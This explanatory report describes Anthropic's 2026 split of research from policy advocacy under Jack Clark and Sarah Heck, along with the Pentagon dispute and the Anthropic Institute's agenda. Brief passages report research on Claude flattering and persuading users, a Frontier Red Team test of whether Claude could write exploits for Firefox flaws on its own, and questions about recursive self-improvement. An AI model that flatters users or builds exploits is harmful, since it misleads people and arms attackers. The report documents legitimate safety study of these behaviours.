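# Jack Clark as Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and Sarah Heck as its Head of Public Policy: how the company divided research from policy advocacy

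## Anthropic's policy work before March 2026 and the two people who changed jobs

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of language models. Former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021. On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced that Jack Clark, a co-founder and until then its head of policy, would move to the new post of Head of Public Benefit. In that post he leads the Anthropic Institute, a unit inside the company that studies and reports on AI's effects on society. Sarah Heck, who had joined as Head of External Affairs, took over the Public Policy team, which presents the company's positions to governments.

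The change put policy advocacy and in-house research under two different people. Policy advocacy, which includes lobbying, aims to persuade governments to adopt a position the company already holds. In-house research is done by a company's employees on its own products or their effects. Outsiders have reason to read the two differently, because a researcher is supposed to publish findings even when they hurt the company's case, while a lobbyist has no such duty. It is harder to say whether a researcher employed by the company will publish them.

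Anthropic's legal structure has some bearing on how it divides research from policy advocacy, but does not determine who does which. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The law lets the directors decide how to balance the two, and members of the public cannot sue them over that decision. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management and investors that elects a majority of its board.

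### Jack Clark as head of policy

Clark comes from Brighton, England, studied the humanities and started out as a reporter. ITU's *Jack Clark*, a profile from the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists The Register and BusinessWeek among the publications he wrote for, and supercomputers and neural networks among his subjects. He sits on the agency's AI commission. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that reporters like him, who covered databases, depended on the readers that colleagues attracted by writing about Justin Bieber. He left journalism for OpenAI, where he became policy director, and then moved to Anthropic.

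Clark, a former journalist, still writes a newsletter about AI research, Import AI, alongside his work at Anthropic. More than 100,000 people read it every week, according to the ITU profile. As head of policy, he briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023, at its first meeting on AI, and testified in June 2025 to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China.

Clark's interview with Cowen, recorded in March 2025, suggests how research and politics already mixed in his job. Anthropic had by then published two reports from its Economic Index, which measures AI's effect on the US economy. Clark forecast that AI would bring economic growth of 3 to 5 per cent, far below the 20 to 30 per cent that some enthusiasts expected. Cowen asked how likely governments were to pass laws shielding half of today's jobs. Clark thought there was a high chance of a political movement that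 would try to freeze jobs "in bureaucratic amber", and he expected the pressure to grow if AI companies and their customers produced too few examples of workers making the transition well. He doubted that such protection would help people over decades. Evidence about jobs therefore mattered to him partly because a lack of it might lead to such laws. This is a reasonable view for a head of policy, but a sceptic might want someone else to collect the evidence because of it.

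By September 2025 Clark was planning to double Anthropic's Washington staff and to open a proper office there in 2026, since the company had outgrown its coworking space. He set out the plan in Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*. The new staff would work on products, policy, and trust and safety. He and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were about to spend a week meeting members of both houses of Congress, including party leaders and committee heads, to tell them that AI products would soon reach far more of their constituents. Clark put the company's recurring revenue at $5 billion a year and called that "small potatoes" compared with what the next year would bring. That remark could serve as both a warning to legislators and a pitch to investors, and the plan did not separate the two.

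Clark also said Anthropic wanted Congress to make AI companies disclose publicly how they assess risks and keep their systems safe. Because no federal law seemed likely soon, the company had just endorsed SB 53, a California bill that would impose transparency requirements on AI developers in that state. Clark told Axios that Anthropic preferred a federal rule, but "under a short timeline world", meaning one in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years, "you've got to try some shots that are available to you." Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

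Anthropic's support for a state law put it at odds with the White House. The Trump administration generally favoured lighter regulation, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* cites, as an example, a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. The provision was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

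### Two complaints about how he spoke of risk

In May 2024, Clark sat on a panel chaired by Senator Cory Booker at the Hill and Valley Forum, a private gathering of lawmakers and technology executives in Washington. Booker asked what legislation he would bring to the Senate floor. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power* (2024), Clark wanted government departments to "aggressively field experimental technology". He also asked for a testing and measurement regime to check whether the technology worked, with more regulation possible if it kept failing. But he thought the greatest risk was "us not using it".

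A critic who worries about the dangers of advanced AI objected that a senator had asked Clark an open question, and that his answer left out the danger most often associated with Anthropic. Clark had not mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or any threat to humanity's survival. The critic concluded that Clark either cared little about misalignment or had not been candid with lawmakers. Clark does not appear to have responded publicly to the criticism.

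The transcript confirms the omission, but the inference about what Clark privately believed is weak because it rests on a few minutes of a friendly panel. Earlier in the session, Clark had called for tests to stop companies from releasing technology that might, without their knowing it, give someone an advantage or help a "non-state actor" do harm. That is a safety concern, though it is about people misusing AI, not AI escaping control. He then added that existing law and testing procedures could mostly handle the rest. Booker had also made the subject less inviting by opening with the remark that he was almost tired of fearful predictions about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and describes himself as a fan of Anthropic, had a different worry, that too much of the session treated AI as a contest between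 the United States and other countries.

Seventeen months later, Clark was criticised for the opposite fault. On 13 October 2025 he shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the essay argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where the technology was heading. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, quoted Clark's post and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture happens when public rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks also held Anthropic chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was hurting start-ups.

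Anthropic responded in a statement from Amodei. It said that it tells the government when it agrees and proposes an alternative when it disagrees, partly because it is a public benefit corporation. It also disputed a charge that its models were politically slanted, citing a Stanford study of how users perceive bias. Before the changes of March 2026, it added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board.

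Sacks offered no proof that Clark's fear was a tactic, and Clark could have been sincerely afraid while working for a company that gains from regulation. But the accusation was easy to believe because Clark ran the team that was asking for the laws. Readers could take anything he wrote about danger as part of that campaign, even an essay that was mostly about his own state of mind.

### Sarah Heck's route to Anthropic

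Heck came to AI policy from diplomacy and from programmes that help people start businesses. The most detailed account of her early career is Concordia's *Sarah Heck*, a biography from an organisation that convenes policy conferences. Before she entered government she was country director in Paraguay for Amigos de las Américas, which runs youth and community projects, and worked at Kissinger McLarty Associates, a firm that advises large companies on their business abroad. At the State Department she held four posts:

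- chief of staff of the Bureau of Educational and Cultural Affairs
- aide to the department's envoy to Muslim communities, for whom she helped plan how to counter violent extremism
- a post in the Office of 21st Century Statecraft, which dealt with technology in diplomacy
- a post in the Bureau of Western Hemisphere Affairs

She then joined the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, as Director for Global Engagement. She worked on entrepreneurship policy, dealings with the private sector, and public diplomacy, a government's effort to win over foreign publics. Amigos de las Américas' *Sarah Heck* lists the same employers in the same order. Neither biography gives the dates of her government work.

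Yeung (2017) reported in *Obama's Former Entrepreneurship Advisor Joins Payments Firm Stripe* that Sarah Heck would start at Stripe in February 2017, as the Obama administration ended. She was to lead external affairs for Atlas, a Stripe service that incorporates foreign founders' companies in Delaware and sets them up with American bank accounts. She already knew Atlas from working on the entrepreneurship side of Obama's 2016 visit to Cuba, when Stripe extended the service there. She later became Stripe's head of entrepreneurship and also advised the Obama Foundation.

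It is less certain when Heck joined Anthropic. The Org, an online directory of company staff, gives June 2024, and the company's announcement of her promotion gives no date. Her first job there was Head of External Affairs. An undated Anthropic advert for that role, which survives as a repost on a job board, described the holder as "the operational leader of Anthropic's policy function", who would help define the company's positions, run its campaigns and "influence critical AI legislation". If the advert matches the job Heck did, she was already managing much of the advocacy while Clark was its public face, and her promotion changed her title more than her daily work. She has led the policy team since March 2026, although in August the company hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide.

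Clark, who now leads the researchers, spent his years at OpenAI and Anthropic in policy posts, and Heck worked in government and external affairs. Neither made a career as a scientist or an economist.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the weeks before Clark and Heck changed jobs, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over a contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add it to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

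Amodei based the refusal partly on what the company knew from training and testing its own models. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He told the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Better test results could in principle answer that objection, but they would do much less to answer his objection to surveillance, which was largely that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law never addressed. Anthropic also argued from principle, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The government thus received the technical findings and the moral position together, from the chief executive.

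On 24 February 2026, Heck and Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in the last attempt at a settlement. Neither side in the later lawsuit disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also pointed out that he had other suppliers who had never raised them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok were both joining GenAI.mil. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The judge's order gives Heck's title at the meeting as Head of Policy, although Anthropic did not announce her promotion until two weeks later. The judge may have taken the title from the account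 she later gave the court.

Anthropic refused to give in, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued the same day, said the company supported every lawful national security use of AI apart from the two exceptions. Such a designation restricts the use of a company's technology in defence work, on the theory that the supplier could enable spying or sabotage. No American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed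 both cases on 9 March, two days before it announced the new posts for Clark and Heck.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main security argument, that Anthropic kept a hidden way into its models after delivery. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press, and Lin held that punishing Anthropic on that basis violated the First Amendment. The government's file on the designation included a long essay by Amodei about AI risk and his interview with the New York Times.

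A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's fear that an over-restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026, and the upheld designation remained in force.

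## What Anthropic announced on 11 March 2026

Two days after it sued the government, Anthropic published a single announcement covering both jobs. Most of it introduced the Anthropic Institute. In a shorter section at the end, Anthropic announced Heck's promotion to Clark's old job and promised that her team would open the company's first Washington office that spring. Clark's position was new, and Anthropic did not name a replacement for Heck as Head of External Affairs.

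Clark's unit, the Institute, absorbed three existing Anthropic research teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic was also planning work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

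### Who reports to whom

The announcement gave no reporting lines for Clark or Heck. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, which drew on plans the company had shared, gave only Heck's. She would report to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who founded the company with her brother Dario and five others. Amodei also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public.

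Anthropic has not said publicly whom Clark reports to. The Information, a technology news site, has an organisation chart of 64 people at the company, but only paying subscribers can see it. Field reported in The Verge (*Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*) that Clark had talked to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, about transparency the week before the launch. This is weak evidence that Clark reports to Amodei, since co-founders presumably talk often.

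The missing reporting line matters because Clark's researchers may publish something that makes Heck's work harder. If both report to Daniela Amodei, one executive oversees the two units and can settle such a conflict before it reaches anyone else. But Clark's standing as a co-founder may matter more than whom he reports to. Once the company goes public, he and the other six co-founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Heck has no part in that control, and a superior would probably find it easier to overrule her.

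Heck may have stopped reporting directly to Daniela Amodei in August, when Anthropic hired Cuéllar as Chief Global Affairs Officer. He also reports to Amodei, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). Since he leads the company's policy work, Heck would normally report to him. This is an inference, because Anthropic mentioned neither Heck nor Clark when it announced his appointment.

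The first reports also disagreed about how fast Heck's team was growing. Axios wrote that Anthropic "is tripling its policy team", and Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* repeated the claim. Field, citing Anthropic, wrote that the team had already tripled in 2025. Both could be right only if the team ended up nine times as large as at the start of 2025, and in September 2025 Clark had spoken only of doubling the Washington staff. The announcement contained no figure. Field's version is safer because it names a year and attributes the number to the company, and Axios may have mistaken a past increase for a plan. The team probably tripled in 2025, and Anthropic intended to keep hiring in 2026 at a rate it did not publish.

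### Settled positions and open questions

Anthropic assigned to the Public Policy team the areas in which it "has defined priorities and perspectives". It listed five:

- model safety and transparency
- protections for energy ratepayers, whose electricity bills might rise as data centres use more power
- investment in infrastructure
- export controls, which for Anthropic chiefly means limits on selling advanced chips abroad
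- democratic leadership in AI, meaning that democracies should stay ahead in the technology

A spokesperson gave Axios much the same list and added a "clear" federal framework for regulating AI.

The Institute's subjects appeared in the announcement as questions, such as how powerful AI will reshape jobs. On the Institute's own page, Anthropic sorts them into four areas:

- AI, jobs and the economy
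- threats and resilience, including how misuse of AI could fracture society
- how AI systems behave in use, and what values they express
- AI research and development, including how people stay involved if AI systems begin to improve themselves

Anthropic thus stated a rule for the Public Policy team but not for the Institute. The natural inference is that the Institute takes the questions Anthropic has not yet answered. But the company did not rule out Institute research on subjects where it already has a position, or explain what happens to a subject once it adopts one.

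Both the Institute and the Public Policy team deal with safety and transparency. The Public Policy team argues for transparency laws, which would make developers disclose the sort of findings the Frontier Red Team makes about dangerous abilities. One of the Institute's founding questions concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. Anthropic asked who should be told if that begins and what rules such systems would need, which are both policy questions. The company had already answered part of the first when it endorsed California's SB 53. National security is shared too, since Field names it among the Public Policy team's issues and the Institute studies threats.

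Within months, Clark was advocating policy himself. In June, a host of the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots asked him whether he would support a law requiring outside laboratories to approve new models before release. "We recently proposed something along those lines," he replied, and began to describe "our policy proposal", according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. A listener would not have guessed that advocacy was now someone else's job, though a co-founder can hardly avoid speaking for his company, and the host had asked him directly.

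Jobs appear only on the Institute's list, although Anthropic's chief executive had already offered an answer to that question. Dario Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent, perhaps within five years. Sixteen days after the announcement, Thompson (2026) asked Clark about the forecast in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*. Clark said he disagreed with it, because the outcome depended on choices that society could still make and because large changes in employment usually take a long time. He also suggested subsidising wages in work such as teaching and nursing. His willingness to contradict Amodei in public is a good sign for a head of research, but he was proposing remedies before his new unit had had time to study much.

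Anthropic had settled positions on several subjects that no one was clearly assigned to research. The Institute's four areas do not include whether export controls slow Chinese developers or whether data centres raise household bills, though both are questions of fact. Yet candid research is most useful to outsiders on the points where Anthropic is asking governments to act. The Institute may study such questions under economics or threats, but the March plan did not commit it to do so.

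### Clark's reasons for moving

Clark told Field that he had been thinking about a role like this since November 2025, and that he changed jobs largely because of the "pace of AI progress". Looking back over the year, he found that he had spent more time on policy matters such as SB 53 than on AI research and development and other subjects he wanted to follow. According to Dastin, SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, requires high-revenue developers to report on their standards and on safety incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

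Clark was on paternity leave for much of the time between the idea and the announcement. On Odd Lots he said that he left in November and returned in February to find that "the entire company felt and worked differently". Staff looked at the data and found that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. That experience prompted one of the Institute's first studies, on recursive self-improvement. It also makes his stated motives more believable, because he had seen the change he says he wanted to study.

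Clark gave Thompson a reason that had less to do with his own interests. He said the technology industry had lost public trust by promising that its products would do only good, and that the Institute would share more data so that society could prepare. When Field asked whether Anthropic could afford long-term research while the Pentagon dispute threatened its income, Clark answered, "People tend to buy trust," and described the company's spending on safety as a "profit center". The two explanations are compatible as long as the Institute's findings reassure customers.

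### The forecast of powerful AI

Clark also told Field that powerful AI would arrive by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean roughly what others call artificial general intelligence. Its announcement refers readers to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei described a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work by itself for days or weeks.

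Clark had given Politico the same date a year earlier, in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Willison wrote that he usually ignores such statements from AI companies, which are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that Clark's newsletter made him take Clark more seriously. A forecast that keeps the same date for a year is more impressive than one that is pushed back as the date approaches. Clark's wording to Politico, "We have this notion", suggests that the forecast was the company's view at least as much as his own. In June he told Odd Lots that he had not expected AI to have "functionally automated all of coding by now", which is strange given that he had been predicting Nobel-level systems for later the same year.

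By early December 2026 the period Clark named had begun but not ended. AI systems already do some of what Amodei described, especially in programming, where Clark said some colleagues no longer write code and instead direct groups of Claude agents. In June, he said researchers still had to choose the agents' lines of inquiry, because agents left to themselves tended towards formulaic work. He also said no AI system could yet build its successor entirely without people. He distinguished this from a weaker kind of self-improvement, in which an AI company works faster because of its own tools, which he said was clearly under way.

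Anthropic still treated the stronger kind as a goal in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as putting "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, at the core of the business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. Amodei's description does not require a system that can build its own successor, so Clark's forecast could come true before Anthropic reaches that goal. If it does, Clark will have guessed far better than most people outside the AI companies would have in March 2025.

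### Whether the Pentagon dispute prompted the change

Early coverage discussed the Institute alongside the lawsuit. Engadget and The Verge mentioned the Pentagon in their headlines, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* noted that Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President. A suspicious reader could conclude either that Anthropic was moving Clark away from a hostile administration or that it wanted good publicity in a bad month.

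Much of the plan predated the crisis. Clark had announced the Washington office in September 2025. The Institute's founding staff included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia. It launched only twelve days after Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, and Anthropic could hardly have planned a research unit, recruited outside academics and merged three teams in that time. Heck, not Clark, had gone with Dario Amodei to the last meeting with Hegseth on 24 February, which fits a handover already under way, though Clark's leave might explain it just as well.

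The November date does not rule out political pressure as a reason for the change, though. The Pentagon had begun pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions that autumn, and in October David Sacks had used Clark's essay to accuse the company of fear-mongering. Anyone planning Anthropic's policy work in November had reason to wonder whether Clark was still the best person to send to the White House. This explanation fits the dates, but neither Anthropic nor the reporters who covered the change offered it, and Clark's own account explains the change without it.

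Clark's denial was also narrower than it sounds. He told Field that the Institute had been in preparation for a while and that the dispute had not "directly changed" its research agenda, but he did not say that the dispute had no influence on when Anthropic announced the Institute. He said it "has affirmed" the decision to give the public more information, because the previous weeks had shown how much people wanted a national conversation about AI. When Thompson raised private control over dangerous technology later that month, Clark declined to discuss the talks with the Pentagon. Most likely, the dispute did not cause the reorganisation but made Anthropic more willing to publicise it.

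Field asked what would happen when the Institute's researchers found something that made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the co-founders had "similar values" about disclosure, that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed on the importance of transparency even when it caused public relations trouble. All of this concerns the intentions of the people in charge, and Clark did not mention any rule that would require them to publish.

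## How the Anthropic Institute is set up

The Institute launched with about 30 people, according to Field. Most of them presumably already worked at Anthropic, because the Institute combined three existing teams and the company named only three founding hires.

### The three founding teams

Societal Impacts has the best-documented history of the three teams. Deep Ganguli writes on his website that he started the team and leads it. In May 2020, he was directing research at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI when he read OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model. According to Index.vn, he saw "nearly no signs of slowing" in how the technology improved with scale, and came to expect major social change within five years. Clark, who now oversees the team, invited him to Anthropic soon afterwards.

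The Societal Impacts team had nine members before it joined the Institute. Patel wrote in *Anthropic's Societal Impacts Team Studies AI's Negative Effects and Faces Sustainability Questions* that the members described their only job as investigating and publishing "inconvenient truths" about how people use AI. One subject was possible harm to users' mental health.

Anthropic's researchers had studied the types of conversation people have with Claude and measured how well it could persuade people and how readily it flattered them. Clark told Field that they had spent less time asking users about their own experience. The Institute therefore planned large-scale social science, with Claude conducting some of the interviews, and a study of emotional dependence on AI. Claude can interview far more people than nine researchers could, but users may be less frank with Claude about their dependence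 on it.

The Frontier Red Team studies the models more than the people who use them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes a project in which the team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether Claude could develop exploits for them on its own. The search could help Firefox's developers fix the browser, and the test measured how much the same model might help an attacker. The team also works on biosecurity and autonomous systems, according to Anthropic's research page in July 2026.

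Economic Research studies work, productivity and economic opportunity. By the time it joined the Institute, it was regularly publishing the Economic Index, and Clark had made public forecasts in its area of research.

### Founding hires and planned work

Anthropic gave each of the three founding hires a separate task. Matt Botvinick leads the work on AI and the rule of law, which includes the planned team on the legal system. He was a resident fellow at Yale Law School but spent most of his career in science, including as a professor of neural computation at Princeton and a senior director of research at Google DeepMind.

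Anton Korinek joined the Economic Research team to lead a study of how AI could change the nature of economic activity. The study is more speculative than the Economic Index, which tracks what people do with AI now. Korinek is on leave from his university, so he has a job to return to if he falls out with Anthropic.

Zoë Hitzig had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and left after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her job at Anthropic is to connect the economics work to "model training and development". The company did not explain what this involves. Presumably, findings about how Claude affects people's work would influence how Anthropic trains later versions, which would give her more say over the product than a researcher at an outside think tank would have.

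Anthropic did not name anyone to lead the other new project, on forecasting AI progress. It planned a small analytical staff to bring together and publicise the Institute's research.

### Staff, computing power and money

Clark told Field that he expected the Institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future. Steady growth at that rate would have brought it to about 50 people by early December 2026 and would bring it to 60 by March 2027. Anthropic does not appear to have published a headcount since the launch, so it is unclear whether the Institute has kept that pace.

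The Institute has no guaranteed computing power. Anthropic dedicates some of its capacity to pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Clark said the company divides the rest week by week according to "what seems most important", and he did not expect any conflicts. But the Institute's researchers need computing power to test models and analyse many conversations, and customers and product teams want it too. Anthropic has not disclosed who decides the weekly allocation. There is no public sign that the Institute has gone without computing power it needed, although outsiders would be unlikely to hear if its researchers had to postpone a study.

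Money is probably less of a constraint. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the share sales, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company has commitments of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It has not published a budget for the Institute, but the salaries of even 60 researchers would be tiny compared with those sums.

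Anthropic also pays for research by people outside the company. Its Fellows programme funds researchers for four months to work on the Institute's questions, with Institute staff as mentors. In June 2026 the company committed an initial $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. According to Goargula AI News (2026), that fund supports research trials and evaluations of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI. The fund's subject overlaps with the work of the Institute's economists, but the $200 million is not the Institute's own budget.

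### How the Institute chooses its questions

Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Institute on 7 May, almost two months after the launch. It contains dozens of questions in four areas. One from each gives an idea of the range:

- **Economic diffusion**, or how AI spreads through the economy. Central banks restrain inflation by adjusting interest rates. Could AI companies, working with governments, use similar "dials" to control how quickly AI spreads in each sector, and would the public benefit?
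- **Threats and resilience.** During the Cold War the American president had a hotline to the Kremlin. What equivalent would governments and AI companies need in a crisis involving AI?
- **AI systems in the wild.** Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a document setting out the values and conduct it wants from the model. How can researchers measure the document's influence on a model once people are using it?
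- **AI-driven R&D.** How could the leaders of AI companies, their boards and governments rehearse for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at a runaway pace?

An honest answer to the question about dials could cost Anthropic money, because the company earns more when AI spreads faster. The agenda also includes the question of whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion. Research on such questions can easily lead to a recommendation about what the law should be.

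The agenda also shows that the Institute will study at least some subjects on which Anthropic already has a position, which the March announcement had not made clear. One question is whether AI makes surveillance cheaper, more effective or both, and another is whether adding AI to military command systems favours the attacker. Both relate to the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon. The agenda covers Heck's other subjects less completely. The economists plan to ask what determines whether a country can get access to AI, which is related to the case for export controls but does not test it directly. The agenda has no question about data centres and household electricity bills.

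Anthropic said it developed the agenda with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and "staff across Anthropic". It did not disclose whether those staff included the Public Policy team, or who makes the final decision on which studies go ahead. The company calls the agenda a living document and invites outsiders to comment on it.

Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to become an increasingly important source of information for the Trust, whose trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, receive pay only for their time, and fill any vacancy among themselves by choosing the new member. If Clark's researchers found a serious problem, they could therefore inform people who have power over the board and no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has not explained whether the Institute reports to the trustees directly or through management, which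 would considerably affect how useful this is. It also has not disclosed whether the trustees can order a study or insist that the company publish one.

Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July, so at least one trustee knows the economic part of the agenda well. Anthropic said his judgement would help it better anticipate how AI affects workforces and economies.

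### What the Institute can see that outsiders cannot

Anthropic says the Institute is inside the company because of the information available there. IT Brief UK lists safety test details, experience deploying models, and how models behave under stress as examples. Staff can also watch AI change their own workplace. In its agenda, Anthropic wrote that it could see software engineering changing radically within the company and early signs of AI speeding up AI research. An outside economist would have to wait until such changes appeared in surveys or company accounts, when they might already be a year old.

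Records of how people use Claude are probably the most valuable of these sources. In one project, the Societal Impacts team used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions between people and AI agents and find out how much autonomy people allow the agents. The study required access to Anthropic's systems.

The company promised in May to share three kinds of information:

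- more detailed and more frequent data from the Economic Index, to give early warning of disruption to jobs
- research on which parts of society most need protection from new security threats
- more detail on how far AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work

These promises set no dates and no minimum amount of data, so Anthropic could keep them generously or barely at all.

Access to one company's records also has limits. Claude's users may differ from the users of rival products, and they do differ from people who use no AI. Outsiders also have difficulty checking results when Anthropic holds the data. Anthropic has tried to reduce this second problem with a pilot, listed on the team's web page, *Societal Impacts*, that gave external researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. These researchers can test some of Anthropic's conclusions, but they still depend on the company to decide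 what to count and how to group it.

Anthropic also intends to use the findings itself. It wrote in the agenda that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", including how to release its technology. It gave the example of research on cyber threats that contributes to Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

### Whether the three teams still belong to it

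By November 2026 the Societal Impacts page did not mention the Institute or indicate that Societal Impacts, Economics (formerly Economic Research) and the Frontier Red Team had a common head. It listed Economics and the Frontier Red Team as separate teams, alongside groups such as Alignment and Interpretability that had never been part of Clark's unit.

All three teams probably still belong to the Institute, and Anthropic probably lists them separately because it organises its research pages by team. The research page already listed them separately in July, only two months after Anthropic had assigned many of the Institute's questions on threats to the Frontier Red Team and much of its work on AI in everyday use to Societal Impacts. The Economic Index was also part of the agenda. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any change, but it has not confirmed the current membership either.

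In July, four months after Clark and Heck divided their responsibilities, Anthropic's website still described Societal Impacts as a technical research team working closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. The November version drops the connection to the Policy team and adds a second purpose, improving Anthropic's models and products. The team's findings now inform changes to Claude's behaviour and new tests. Users may well benefit, since a team that discovers harmful flattery can help to reduce it. But the added purpose is a significant change for a team whose members once described publishing inconvenient truths as their only job.

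### What "Head of Public Benefit" covers

When Anthropic created Clark's post, the only duty it described was leading the Institute. His title suggests a wider job, because "public benefit" is part of the name of Anthropic's legal form and the company also uses the phrase for its philanthropy.

Daniela Amodei has been more visible than Clark in the company's other public-benefit work. She spoke to Fortune (2026) about Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that places 1,000 people early in their careers with American nonprofits for a year. Anthropic pays the participants and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude.

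Amodei also wrote the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company released in October and plans to repeat every year. In it Anthropic assesses its progress towards five goals, which it calls pillars:

- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making safe practice universal, with laws to enforce it
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity and human flourishing
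- sharing AI's benefits with everyone

In the foreword, Amodei promises an "honest accounting" and gives examples of existing benefits. One is that the World Health Organization's Africa office can now produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. He also draws on a survey of 81,000 Claude users by the Societal Impacts team, which is part of the Institute. The Trust, a body separate from management, wrote a closing commentary on the company's assessment of itself.

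Two of the five goals overlap with Heck's work. Her team argues for safety laws and for democracies to stay ahead in AI, and the report counts progress towards both as a public benefit, alongside medical research and aid to clinics. Anthropic may be right to count it that way, but someone who opposes those policies would regard the progress as a lobbying success. The report does not follow the division between research and advocacy that Anthropic made in March.

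Clark's part in the report is unclear. *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's web page introducing it, quotes Amodei but does not name Clark. He may have contributed, but Anthropic has not presented him as the person responsible.

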